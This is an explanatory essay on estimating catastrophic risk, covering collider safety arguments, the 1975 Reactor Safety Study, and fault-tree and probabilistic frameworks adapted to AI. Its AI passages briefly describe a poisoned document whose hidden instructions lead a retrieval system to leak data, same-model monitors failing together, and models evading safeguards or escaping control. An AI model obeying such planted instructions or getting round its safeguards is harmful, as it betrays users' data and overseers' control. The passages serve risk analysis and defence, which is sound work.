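In both of the lower rows, the second argument is equally reliable on its own. The totals differ about fiftyfold because the two arguments share more assumptions in one row than in the other. Combining methods therefore helps more when they share fewer assumptions, just as a backup safeguard adds little if the fault that disables the main safeguard also disables the backup.

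The collider safety arguments share some assumptions. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, noted that flaws in the astronomical limits would not affect the theoretical case against strangelets. But Kent later warned that deriving the limits from astronomy also requires theory, so an error in the theory might undermine both arguments.

A connection between arguments can also help. Black holes would have to shed their charge to become neutral, and according to Ellis and colleagues, that process rests on much the same principles as Hawking radiation. If Hawking radiation doesn't exist, the black holes would probably keep their charge and the Earth would have stopped them. Discovering that it doesn't exist would ruin the first argument but strengthen the second. So besides counting the arguments, assessors need to ask what would make each one fail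 and whether the others would still hold.

### Where arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation to make the chance of a flaw easier to judge. The theory is the general science, the model applies it to the specific case, and the calculation produces the number. An argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was wrong because his theory was incomplete. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because of a flawed model. Its designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

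Ord and colleagues collected what evidence they could on how common errors are:

- **Retractions.** Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. One statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- **Statistics.** In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly through rounding and copying.
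- **Drug doses.** Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of doses wrong, although lives depend on them.

None of these rates comes from physics or safety reports. A rounding error rarely overturns a paper's conclusion, so the 11% figure is a poor measure of serious flaws. The retraction rate is closer to the probability used in the formula, and "Probing the Improbable" treats it as a minimum, since a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it.

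The colliders provide more direct evidence. The CERN theorists' strangelet paper needed about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The paper did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They repaired the argument and still found a yearly risk below one in a trillion, but by then RHIC had been running for five years. One of the LHC's magnets broke apart in a 2007 test because the designers had overlooked a basic balance of forces, a simpler mistake that, as Johnson recounts, four engineering reviews had missed.

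### Objections and replies

A flawed argument might also have overstated the danger, and Ord and colleagues accept this objection for risks in general. But if a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, the true chance could be much higher and can be only slightly lower. For the same reason, doubt about a report that called disaster nearly certain would lower the estimate.

Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work could ever show that anything is safe. The paper accepts that some doubt always remains, but independent arguments reduce it, and at some point it is small enough for the stakes. The paper's reasoning also doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though that could conceivably end the world. No known mechanism links dropping a pencil to such a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one.

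They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the published figure of one in a billion. The 10% chance that one in a million is correct still raises the estimate to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the published figure.

### The verdict on the colliders

Ord and colleagues praised the LHC work for its thoroughness and said its three arguments were much stronger together than any one alone, but they concluded that the work should not be the final word on the risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, and 6.5 billion people are at stake, the chance that the safety case is flawed and disaster follows must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a serious flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15%. Ord and colleagues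 thought it would be overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

The chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is the least certain number in the calculation. A mistake about the ages of white dwarfs would not make black holes any more likely to form, so many physicists would put this chance far below 0.15%. They may well be right, but the safety reports contain no estimate of it, and the formula shows that the conclusion depends on it much more than on the precision of the cosmic-ray counts.

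The paper recommends having other people repeat the calculations and looking for separate theories and models that reach the same result. It also takes up the physicist Francesco Calogero's proposal to set up two teams, one to assess the risk objectively and one to argue that the danger is real, and then have them take turns criticising each other.

### Who could judge

In 2008, a US judge dismissed a lawsuit by opponents of the LHC for lack of jurisdiction. Johnson asked what a judge with jurisdiction could have done. The physics is beyond most judges, and few experts are disinterested, since CERN says half the world's particle physicists do research there. Four of the five members of the 2008 safety group belonged to CERN's Theory Division. One of them, John Ellis, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion", although he also said that people had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate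 its safety.

Johnson proposes examining the people and the process as well as the physics. A court would ask how likely it is that the underlying theory is defective, that the scientific work contains mistakes, that the scientists have been credulous or neglectful, and that bias has influenced them. In the 2017 chapter, he adds that long chains of reasoning are more suspect than short ones, because each judgement call is another chance for bias to affect the result. He also suggests comparing what experts say about their own experiment with what they say in other contexts. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall was confident about the LHC but warned that financial experts had ignored unlikely events and had conflicts of interest.

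These questions can help a judge who cannot check the equations estimate the chance of a flaw. They do not show how likely disaster is if the argument is flawed, or how much risk is acceptable. Kent wanted society to agree on limits on acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, with experts who have no stake in the experiment taking part in the debate. The Brookhaven and CERN panels consisted entirely of physicists.

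### Small and large estimates

The correction matters most when the published estimate is tiny. If the estimate is 10%, allowing for a small chance of error might raise it to 10.001%, a change that Ord and colleagues say has little significance. Estimates of AI catastrophe, including many from forecasting panels, are often in whole percentages. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) describes the claimed probabilities as "very far from tiny". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Fortune (2025), said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable.

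The reasoning behind those estimates may be much less reliable than the reasoning in a physics paper, but then the first objection applies and doubt can move the estimate either way. If an argument puts the risk at 10% and has an even chance of being wrong, someone who would otherwise say 2% ends up at 6%, and someone who would otherwise say 30% ends up at 20%.

The formula has more force against people who say the risk from AI is negligible. Price asks whether they have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong. Suppose a company calculates that a new model has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the company's figure.

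In May 2025 Tegmark, by then a prominent AI safety campaigner, urged AI companies to calculate their risks as physicists had before the first atomic test in 1945, when some feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He put the chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). PC Gamer reported that he wanted companies to calculate "the probability that we will lose control over it", which he called the Compton constant.

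The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton. In a 1959 interview, he reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not find a basis for the number. The Los Alamos laboratory's analysis, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, gave strong physical reasons why the atmosphere would not ignite, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". AI companies that follow the example should therefore publish the reasoning behind their number, so that outsiders can check it for flaws.

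## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and its adaptation to AI

In the early 1970s, nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened, much as AI developers do now. The standard types of American reactor had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. Unlike the collider physicists, the engineers could draw on past failures of similar parts, because reactors consist largely of pumps, valves, pipes and generators, and plenty of those had failed in other power stations and in chemical plants. If a meltdown takes a combination of ordinary failures, an analyst can work out its probability from the probabilities of those failures. Probabilistic risk assessment does this by breaking an accident into events, giving each a probability and combining them into an overall figure.

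An earlier attempt relied on asking experts. In 1957, a government study estimated that a severe accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, experts who were polled put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but the Atomic Energy Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

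In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a new study under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study involved 60 people, took three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator by the time the study was finished, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often known by its report number, WASH-1400. The NRC calls it the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment.

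### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with an initial failure and traces what could follow. In the study's simplified example, a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water. The outcome then depends on electric power, the emergency cooling system, the system that removes radioactivity from the air, and the containment building. Each of the four either works or fails, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sequences. Nothing else can operate without power, so some of these sequences are impossible, and removing them cuts the number by about half.

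The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of the events in it. Suppose the pipe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking in a year, and emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100 when needed. The chance of both is 1 in a million per year. The analyst must estimate each probability under the conditions of that sequence, since a pump may be less reliable when it is full of hot steam.

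A fault tree starts with the accident, called the top event, and works backward to its causes. The study illustrates this with a loss of electric power to the safety systems. These systems need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls that switch the alternating current on. Losing either is enough to cause the top event, so an OR gate joins the two. When probabilities are small, they can be added at an OR gate, so if each supply has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about 0.002.

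Alternating current can come from the grid or from the plant's own diesel generators. The plant loses alternating current only if both sources fail, so an AND gate joins the two failures. If the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. The tree continues downward until it reaches parts with known failure rates, such as a single valve.

Rasmussen's team used event trees to identify which systems mattered in each accident, and fault trees to calculate the probability that each system would fail. This let the team estimate the failure rate of a system that had never failed as a whole.

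### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying failure probabilities can quickly produce very small numbers, but the result is wrong if the failures are connected. Suppose a plant has two safeguards, and each fails 1% of the time. If they are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause, such as a technician who sets both of them wrongly on the same visit. The shared cause disables both 0.1% of the time. Each safeguard also fails separately about 0.9% of the time. The chance that both fail is then:

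0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108

That is about 1 time in 925, nearly 11 times as often as before, although neither safeguard has become less reliable. Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared cause. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the risk only to about 1 in 1,000, whereas with three independent safeguards it would be 1 in a million.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, or a common mode failure in the study's terms. Rasmussen's team looked for such failures at every stage. If one operator performed several tasks, or one crew serviced several components at once, they treated the errors as connected. They also rechecked the most important accident sequences by hand for links they had missed.

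AI safeguards can also fail from a shared cause. A company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, then use a second copy of the same model to check its answers. A disguised request that gets past the first copy may well get past the second, so an analyst who knew that each copy fails 1% of the time would still know little about how often both fail.

### The study's results

The study put the chance of a core meltdown, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors the US expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. Most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant, and the most likely number of deaths was less than one.

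The Reactor Safety Study used a computer to estimate the risk of rarer disasters from 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. It estimated the chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 or more people soon afterwards at 1 in 100 million per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, the chance is 1 in a million per year, which the executive summary compared to the chance of a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American population centre.

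The inputs were much less certain than these comparisons suggest. The team assumed that most failure rates could be wrong by a factor of three or ten in either direction, and a few by a factor of 30. It combined these ranges by repeated random simulation, and in its charts of deaths it gave the accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. The team therefore claimed to know the probability of a disaster involving hundreds of parts, several operators and the weather about as precisely as the failure rate of a typical valve.

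The Reactor Safety Study did not judge whether the risk was acceptable, and said that "a broader segment of society" should decide. It acknowledged that nobody could prove the trees contained every important accident, and that two analysts would probably draw different trees for the same system. But it considered a serious omission unlikely, because a large release required the fuel to melt and engineers understood how that could happen.

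### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, especially about the executive summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The group could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the error bounds on them were "greatly understated" (Hendrie, 1979). In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent Congress the commission's response.

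The group gave three reasons: there was too little data in many cases, Rasmussen's team could not quantify common-cause failures, and some of its statistical methods were questionable. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the group had no reason to think the team had overstated or understated the risk itself, but was sure the team had understated the uncertainty.

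The team had consulted widely, as the risk standards now advise. It sent a draft to environmental groups, lawyers, industry and other agencies, and received about 90 letters. But the review also found that the team had evaded or not acknowledged some sound criticisms, and that the report was so unclear that reviewers had trouble following its reasoning.

Lewis's group still considered fault trees and event trees the best available tools, provided that analysts had adequate data. The NRC accepted the group's praise and criticism, withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or rank accident sequences if they took the criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

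### Three Mile Island

Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Coolant had escaped through a valve that stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the 1975 study had identified small leaks of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. This was a success for the method, since much of the discussion of safety at the time was about the sudden rupture of a very large pipe.

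The accident also exposed a weakness in the trees, which allowed only for a complete core melt or none at all because the team could not calculate what would happen in between. The study also predicted that a molten core would eventually get through the containment building or the ground beneath it. At Three Mile Island about half of the core melted, but both the reactor vessel and the containment held, so this prediction was too pessimistic.

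The accident suggests that the study's estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too low, but one event is weak evidence. The study's figures imply less than a 2% chance of a meltdown among 100 reactors in the three and a half years between its publication and the accident, and the US had fewer than 100. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body funded by utilities, argued that the study's figures were too optimistic by less than a factor of four, if at all, and were probably too pessimistic. Even if the true risk was four times the estimate, the chance of a meltdown in that period would have been only about 7%.

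The accident revived probabilistic risk assessment. Commissions that investigated it called for more use of the method, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect. Wellock attributes part of the original trouble to the wish to prove reactors safe. Once analysts no longer had to do that, they could use the trees to look for ways to make reactors safer. An AI company that needs a low risk estimate to release a model is in much the same position as the Atomic Energy Commission was.

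### A fault tree for superintelligence

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied the fault tree to AI in a 2017 paper, *A model of pathways to artificial superintelligence catastrophe for risk and decision analysis*. The top event is a global catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is much more intelligent than people in every respect. They focused on AI that reaches this level by repeatedly improving itself. The events and conditions beneath the top event concern both the AI and the people who develop and manage it. Barrett and Baum also marked where people could intervene to reduce the risk.

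The fault tree for superintelligence takes its structure from published writing on the subject and leaves the probabilities for later work. This was sensible because the data needed to estimate them don't exist. Rasmussen's team could trace each branch down to a part, such as a valve or switch, that had failed many times before. A tree for superintelligence ends in events such as a failed attempt to control a system that has not been built, and there are no past failures from which to calculate a rate. The tree can still show which conditions have to occur together, and therefore where preventing one of them would block a whole route to catastrophe.

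### Searching for hazards by aspect

Researchers at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment have built a broader method, with a spreadsheet workbook for carrying it out. As Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain, an analyst cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. The system may also find new ways to fail while people are using it. They therefore look for hazards by going through the properties of the AI system and the parts of the world that it could affect, which they call aspects. There are four categories:

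- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as reasoning, acting autonomously or using software tools.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows about dangerous subjects, including the life sciences and critical infrastructure.
- **Affordances** are the conditions that let it act, such as internet access, weak access controls or the speed at which it runs.
- **Impact domains** are where the harm occurs: individuals, society and the biosphere.

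The categories divide into ten groups and then into individual aspects. The assessors imagine each aspect at the highest level plausible for this system, hold everything else constant and ask what new harm becomes possible. For example, they might consider a system with its present knowledge of biology but unrestricted access to laboratory equipment. They look for harm from competence, where the system does something dangerous well, and from incompetence, where it does something useful badly. They can also examine pairs of aspects that are more dangerous together.

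This search is more systematic than starting with the dangers people discuss most, but it starts from a list of AI aspects that someone else wrote. In the London clinic, both groups missed hazards that lay outside their shared map, and assessors who use the same list could likewise miss hazards outside it. Wisakanto and colleagues recognise that the categories and examples may anchor people's thinking, and they tell assessors to add hazards of their own.

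### Following one pathway

The assessors next trace how each hazard could lead to harm. They can use event trees to work forward from a property of the system, or fault trees to work backward from a harm. Doing both helps them find gaps, because working backward may reveal a cause they missed when working forward.

One published example involves an AI system that looks up documents before it answers questions. The pathway starts with the system's capability to manage its own data, in this case by taking in outside documents. The hazard is that an attacker could submit a document with hidden instructions, which the system adds to its store. Later, while handling a routine query, the system retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards sensitive data to someone who should not have it. The harm is a breach of confidentiality, in the impact domain of individuals' privacy and security.

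Wisakanto and colleagues give no probabilities for this example, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the document into the store, the system has a 3 in 10 chance of later retrieving it and following the instructions, and the controls on outgoing data have a 1 in 10 chance of missing the leak. Each attempt then has a 3 in 1,000 chance of success. If 100 attackers each try once in a year and the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one leak is about 26%.

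However, the attempts may not be independent. If the controls on outgoing data either catch every leak of this kind or miss them all, the 100 attempts share a cause, and the yearly probability cannot exceed the 1 in 10 chance that the controls have this gap. This assumption changes the answer considerably, even though the description of the pathway stays the same, and a test of the system could check it.

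### Bands instead of exact figures

Under the framework, assessors choose a severity band and a likelihood band, which avoids claiming more precision than the evidence allows. The severity bands cover deaths, money, jobs, the environment and social order, but deaths show the scale most clearly.

| Severity level | Name | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 or more |
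| 3 | Severe | 700 or more |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 or more |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million or more |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more |

The boundaries come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, a series in which each number is the sum of the two before it. From 21, the next boundaries are 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on, with rounding. The gaps widen at each step because the harm from AI might grow more than proportionately as it spreads through society. The formula gives a convenient scale but is not evidence of how large AI accidents will be.

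Most of the likelihood levels cover a factor of ten. The highest runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, the next from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on. Assessors estimate the likelihood of each step in a pathway, combine the estimates, and choose the level for the whole scenario over a stated period, such as one year or five. They record their evidence and assumptions, and note how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong.

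The published scales contain some errors. The example for odds between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is rolling a double six three times in a row, which has odds of 1 in 46,656. In the severity table, 12 million people unemployed for a year is level 4, while 15,000 is level 5. The $40 billion threshold for economic damage at level 4 also looks about ten times too low compared with the thresholds for neighbouring levels. These errors are easy to correct, but the examples are meant to help assessors calibrate their judgement, and someone who relies on the dice example could misplace a scenario by two levels.

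### The report card

A table converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The workbook then produces a report card with the highest risk level in each group of aspects and the highest overall. It can also sort the scenarios by the kind of breakdown they might contribute to, such as failure of infrastructure or government. A matrix shows how many scenarios fall into each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log records the reasoning.

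When assessors disagree substantially, they compare their assumptions and may revise their estimates. The final result uses the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk. Taking the maximum also prevents a serious scenario from being hidden in an average with many minor ones.

But the report card shows only the highest risk level of any single scenario, which can understate the total risk. Suppose an assessment finds 20 separate ways for a system to cause a severe accident, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance. Together they have about a 1 in 250 chance, which is one likelihood level higher, but the report card gives the same result as it would for one of them alone. Rasmussen's team added up its accident sequences for this reason. A company that compares the report card with a limit on total risk could wrongly conclude that a system is within the limit.

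### The framework since publication

The workbook described in the 2025 paper was an early version (0.9.1-alpha) in its first user tests. Experts in risk assessment had commented on the framework and particularly liked the tracing in both directions and the record of uncertainty. They also asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before an assessment begins. Wisakanto and colleagues planned to publish full case studies. Their worked examples show how to describe a pathway, but not whether two teams would score the same system similarly.

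*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art. It describes the framework as a "robust and defensible" method on which other kinds of risk model can build. Wisakanto co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent assessment. A better test would be to have several teams apply the framework to the same AI system and compare their results, as the European exercises did with the ammonia plants.

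### What the trees leave out

The main objection to using these methods for AI is that nobody can list the failure modes in advance. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound how their systems can fail, while the most capable AI models have general abilities and operate in open-ended environments. The Reactor Safety Study could argue that every large radioactive release required melted fuel, but no equivalent event is required for every AI catastrophe.

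The possibility of deliberate action makes failure probabilities even harder to estimate. The 1975 study did not estimate the risk of sabotage. Unlike a faulty valve, an attacker who uses an AI model looks for ways around the safety system, and a sufficiently capable model might do so itself. The probability that a safeguard fails then depends on what the attacker has learned about it, so a failure rate measured last year may no longer apply.

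Another objection is that many social harms do not fit the structure of the trees, in which each branch normally has two outcomes, success or failure, and events follow a fixed order. In another example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an AI system makes slightly biased medical diagnoses. The small harms add up, other hospitals adopt similar models, and doctors adapt their practice until they depend on them. No particular component fails, and the later steps feed back into the earlier ones. The framework has terms for such processes, such as "accumulation" and "entrainment", but they do not measure how strong a feedback loop is. Bayesian networks can represent partial dependence between causes better than a simple tree, though assessors must still find a source for the probabilities.

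These objections are strong when a fault tree is used to estimate the overall risk of AI catastrophe. Adding a missing cause under an OR gate can only raise the probability of the top event, so a tree with correct but incomplete branches gives a lower bound. If the branch probabilities are also guesses, the total may not even be a lower bound. The possibility of a flaw in the argument, which dominated the collider calculations, applies here to the whole structure of the tree.

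These objections are weaker against drawing the tree at all. Any company that decides to release a model has made assumptions about who might misuse it, which safeguards would stop them and whether those safeguards could fail together. If the company draws an AND gate between two filters and multiplies their failure rates, an outsider can ask for evidence that the filters fail independently. An outsider has little to examine if the company only writes "our filters make this very unlikely". In the earlier example, the risk could change elevenfold depending on whether the filters were independent.

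The history of the Reactor Safety Study supports this more limited use. The NRC lost confidence in the study's overall probability within four years, but the study's warning about small leaks and operator error was sound, and engineers could have acted on it without knowing whether the chance of a meltdown was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 5,000. The NRC's 1979 instructions would suit AI companies fairly well. They were to use the trees to compare designs and decide which safeguards need work, and not to rely on an absolute probability without enough data to support it.

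## Two reviews of methods for catastrophic risk

Fault trees and event trees are only two of the techniques an assessor could choose. Two reviews have tried to narrow the choice for catastrophic risks. One is for researchers who want to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and the other is for AI companies that have to decide what to do about the risk.

### Putting numbers on existential hazards

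Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard, including asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They used "existential" broadly, to cover human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and the major catastrophes that people associate with either. They divided the methods behind the claims into four families.

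Analytical arguments use no evidence about any particular hazard. The best known is the doomsday argument. Its premise is that we probably don't live in the first 5% of human history, which would make the total length of that history unlikely to be more than 20 times its length so far. Estimates from different versions range from under a 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years to a 20% chance within a century.

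Modelling approaches estimate risk from things people can observe. A toy model might extrapolate from the rate of past eruptions, or multiply the chances of a few steps, such as a laboratory infection followed by a failure to contain it. More elaborate approaches include fault trees, Bayesian networks and adaptations of large existing models, such as climate models.

Subjective approaches rely on one person's opinion or the average of survey responses. Structured approaches also start from opinions, but organisers might give more weight to experts with a good track record, train the experts, have them exchange reasons in a Delphi panel, or let people trade on the outcome in a prediction market.

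Beard and colleagues scored ten methods on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. Uncertainty is how well it handles and reports people's biases and the gaps in their knowledge. Accessibility is whether a small research group could use it, and utility is whether the results help with policy and communication.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
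|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Toy models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
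| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Every method scored low or very low on at least one criterion. Bayesian networks, adapted large models and enhanced elicitation were the best overall, but all three are hard to use. The scores are informal judgements, and there is no record of existential catastrophes to check them against.

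A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which every event has a table giving its probability for each combination of its direct causes. It can therefore represent safeguards that tend to fail together. But an event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and when evidence is sparse, the result depends heavily on the analyst's starting values. When the review came out, nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk.

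Toy models are much easier to build, but their results can be almost meaningless. Two groups used the same toy model to estimate the risk that laboratory research on influenza would cause a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on subjective opinion, and most predictions about AI came from simple surveys. A survey's result can depend on how the answers are combined. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 10%, 50% and 90%, in the same order. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%. Multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%, so the survey's organisers could report either 25% or 9% as the group's view.

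Beard and colleagues therefore wanted more structured elicitation for AI. To show how much the questioning can matter, they describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. The experts tended to deny that this could happen, and an ordinary survey would have recorded that answer. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and had them think about what properties it would need. Afterward, only one expert still called it impossible, now arguing that public health measures would always be enough.

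Beard and colleagues also disagreed with two earlier reviewers, Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, who had proposed that a panel of experts see the results of every method and then make an overall judgement. They feared that this would blend quite different perspectives into one and introduce bias. Their concern usefully qualifies the advice to use several techniques, because if a panel merges the results into one figure, nobody can see where they conflicted. Decision-makers will still need to weigh the results together, so the best protection is to publish the separate results alongside any combined one.

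### Baum's reply

Seth Baum, who had helped draw the fault tree for superintelligence, answered with a paper later in 2020. Baum's own summary is GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (GCRI is the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum directs). The main objection is that many of the studies had measured the wrong thing. The probability of an existential catastrophe from some event has two parts:

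P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

Here P₁ is the probability of an event, such as a nuclear war, and P₂ is the probability that the event, if it happens, is severe enough to count as an existential catastrophe. If nuclear war had a 10% chance of happening, and a 5% chance of destroying civilisation if it did, the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war would be 0.5%. Most of the studies did not estimate P₂ for the collapse of civilisation, so they did not estimate the probability of existential catastrophe as Beard and colleagues defined it. Estimating P₂ requires a different kind of research, on how well the survivors would cope.

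The answer also depends on the threshold for catastrophe. According to *Extinction of the human species*, one proposed definition of a global catastrophe starts at 10 million deaths, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population, which is now about 80 times as many people. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, adds that nobody knows how much damage would make collapse irreversible, so the threshold should be given as a range. The distinction matters for AI because the chance that a model escapes its developer's control is a P₁, which doesn't measure how many people would die.

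Baum also found that the methods that scored well on rigour, uncertainty and utility scored badly on accessibility, and vice versa. Good estimates take work, and according to GCRI they are worth that work only when they affect a decision. If a measure reduces a risk and has no downside, people should take it whatever the probability, but few measures against AI risk have no downside. A company that delays a release loses money and perhaps its lead, and a manager weighing those losses needs some idea of the size of the risk.

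In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but said that researchers could easily improve on both. Their original review noted that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, and that setting out one's reasoning takes almost no effort, but that few people who had published estimates did either.

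### Ten techniques for AI companies

Koessler and Schuett had a more practical aim. They started with IEC 31010 and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which gave them more than 100. They excluded techniques that

- cover only risks to the organisation and not to society,
- neglect unlikely but extreme outcomes,
- help people perform routine tasks reliably, or
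- come from the study of hardware failures.

Value at risk, a measure of likely financial losses, fails on the first two counts. The last two exclusions may be temporary. For example, techniques for preventing human error will become relevant if employees start supervising a dangerous AI system every day.

Among the rest, they prioritized techniques that can handle complex interactions between events, combine the views of different people and clarify future developments. They also preferred qualitative techniques, because the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is especially hard to quantify. They still kept some quantitative techniques, because they think companies should at least try to use numbers, which make concerns concrete and easier to compare. Where several techniques were very similar, they picked one.

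| Step | Technique | Strength of recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Recommended |
| Identification | Risk typologies and taxonomies | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Causal mapping | Recommended |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Encouraged |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Recommended |
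| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Checklists | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Strongly recommended |

"Encouraged", the weakest of the three grades, went to techniques that take a lot of time or, in the case of checklists, are most useful in large organisations.

In the fishbone method, analysts put an unwanted event at the head of a diagram and trace its causes along "bones", which are categories such as people, equipment and procedures, by repeatedly asking why. The method is quick, but leaving out a category means missing the causes in it. Typologies and taxonomies sort known risks into categories, and an empty category can reveal a risk nobody has considered. Koessler and Schuett advise keeping at least two typologies, since any single one will leave out some risks.

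In causal mapping, a group writes down events, draws arrows between them and looks for feedback loops. A company might use it to study how an outside audit would change its competitors' behaviour. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate the probability of each event, first alone and then assuming, one at a time, that each of the others has happened. Ten events require 100 estimates. With checklists, staff answer standard questions before common decisions, such as whether to publish a piece of research, so that the risk team does not have to examine every decision.

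Some of the exclusions are surprising. Koessler and Schuett cite the London clinic experiment as support for using several techniques, but reject SWIFT and FMEA, the methods it was based on. They thought SWIFT was too similar to the fishbone method and FMEA was too simple for catastrophic AI risk. They also rejected Bayesian networks, one of the best methods in the earlier review, because they thought cross-impact analysis captures more complex interactions.

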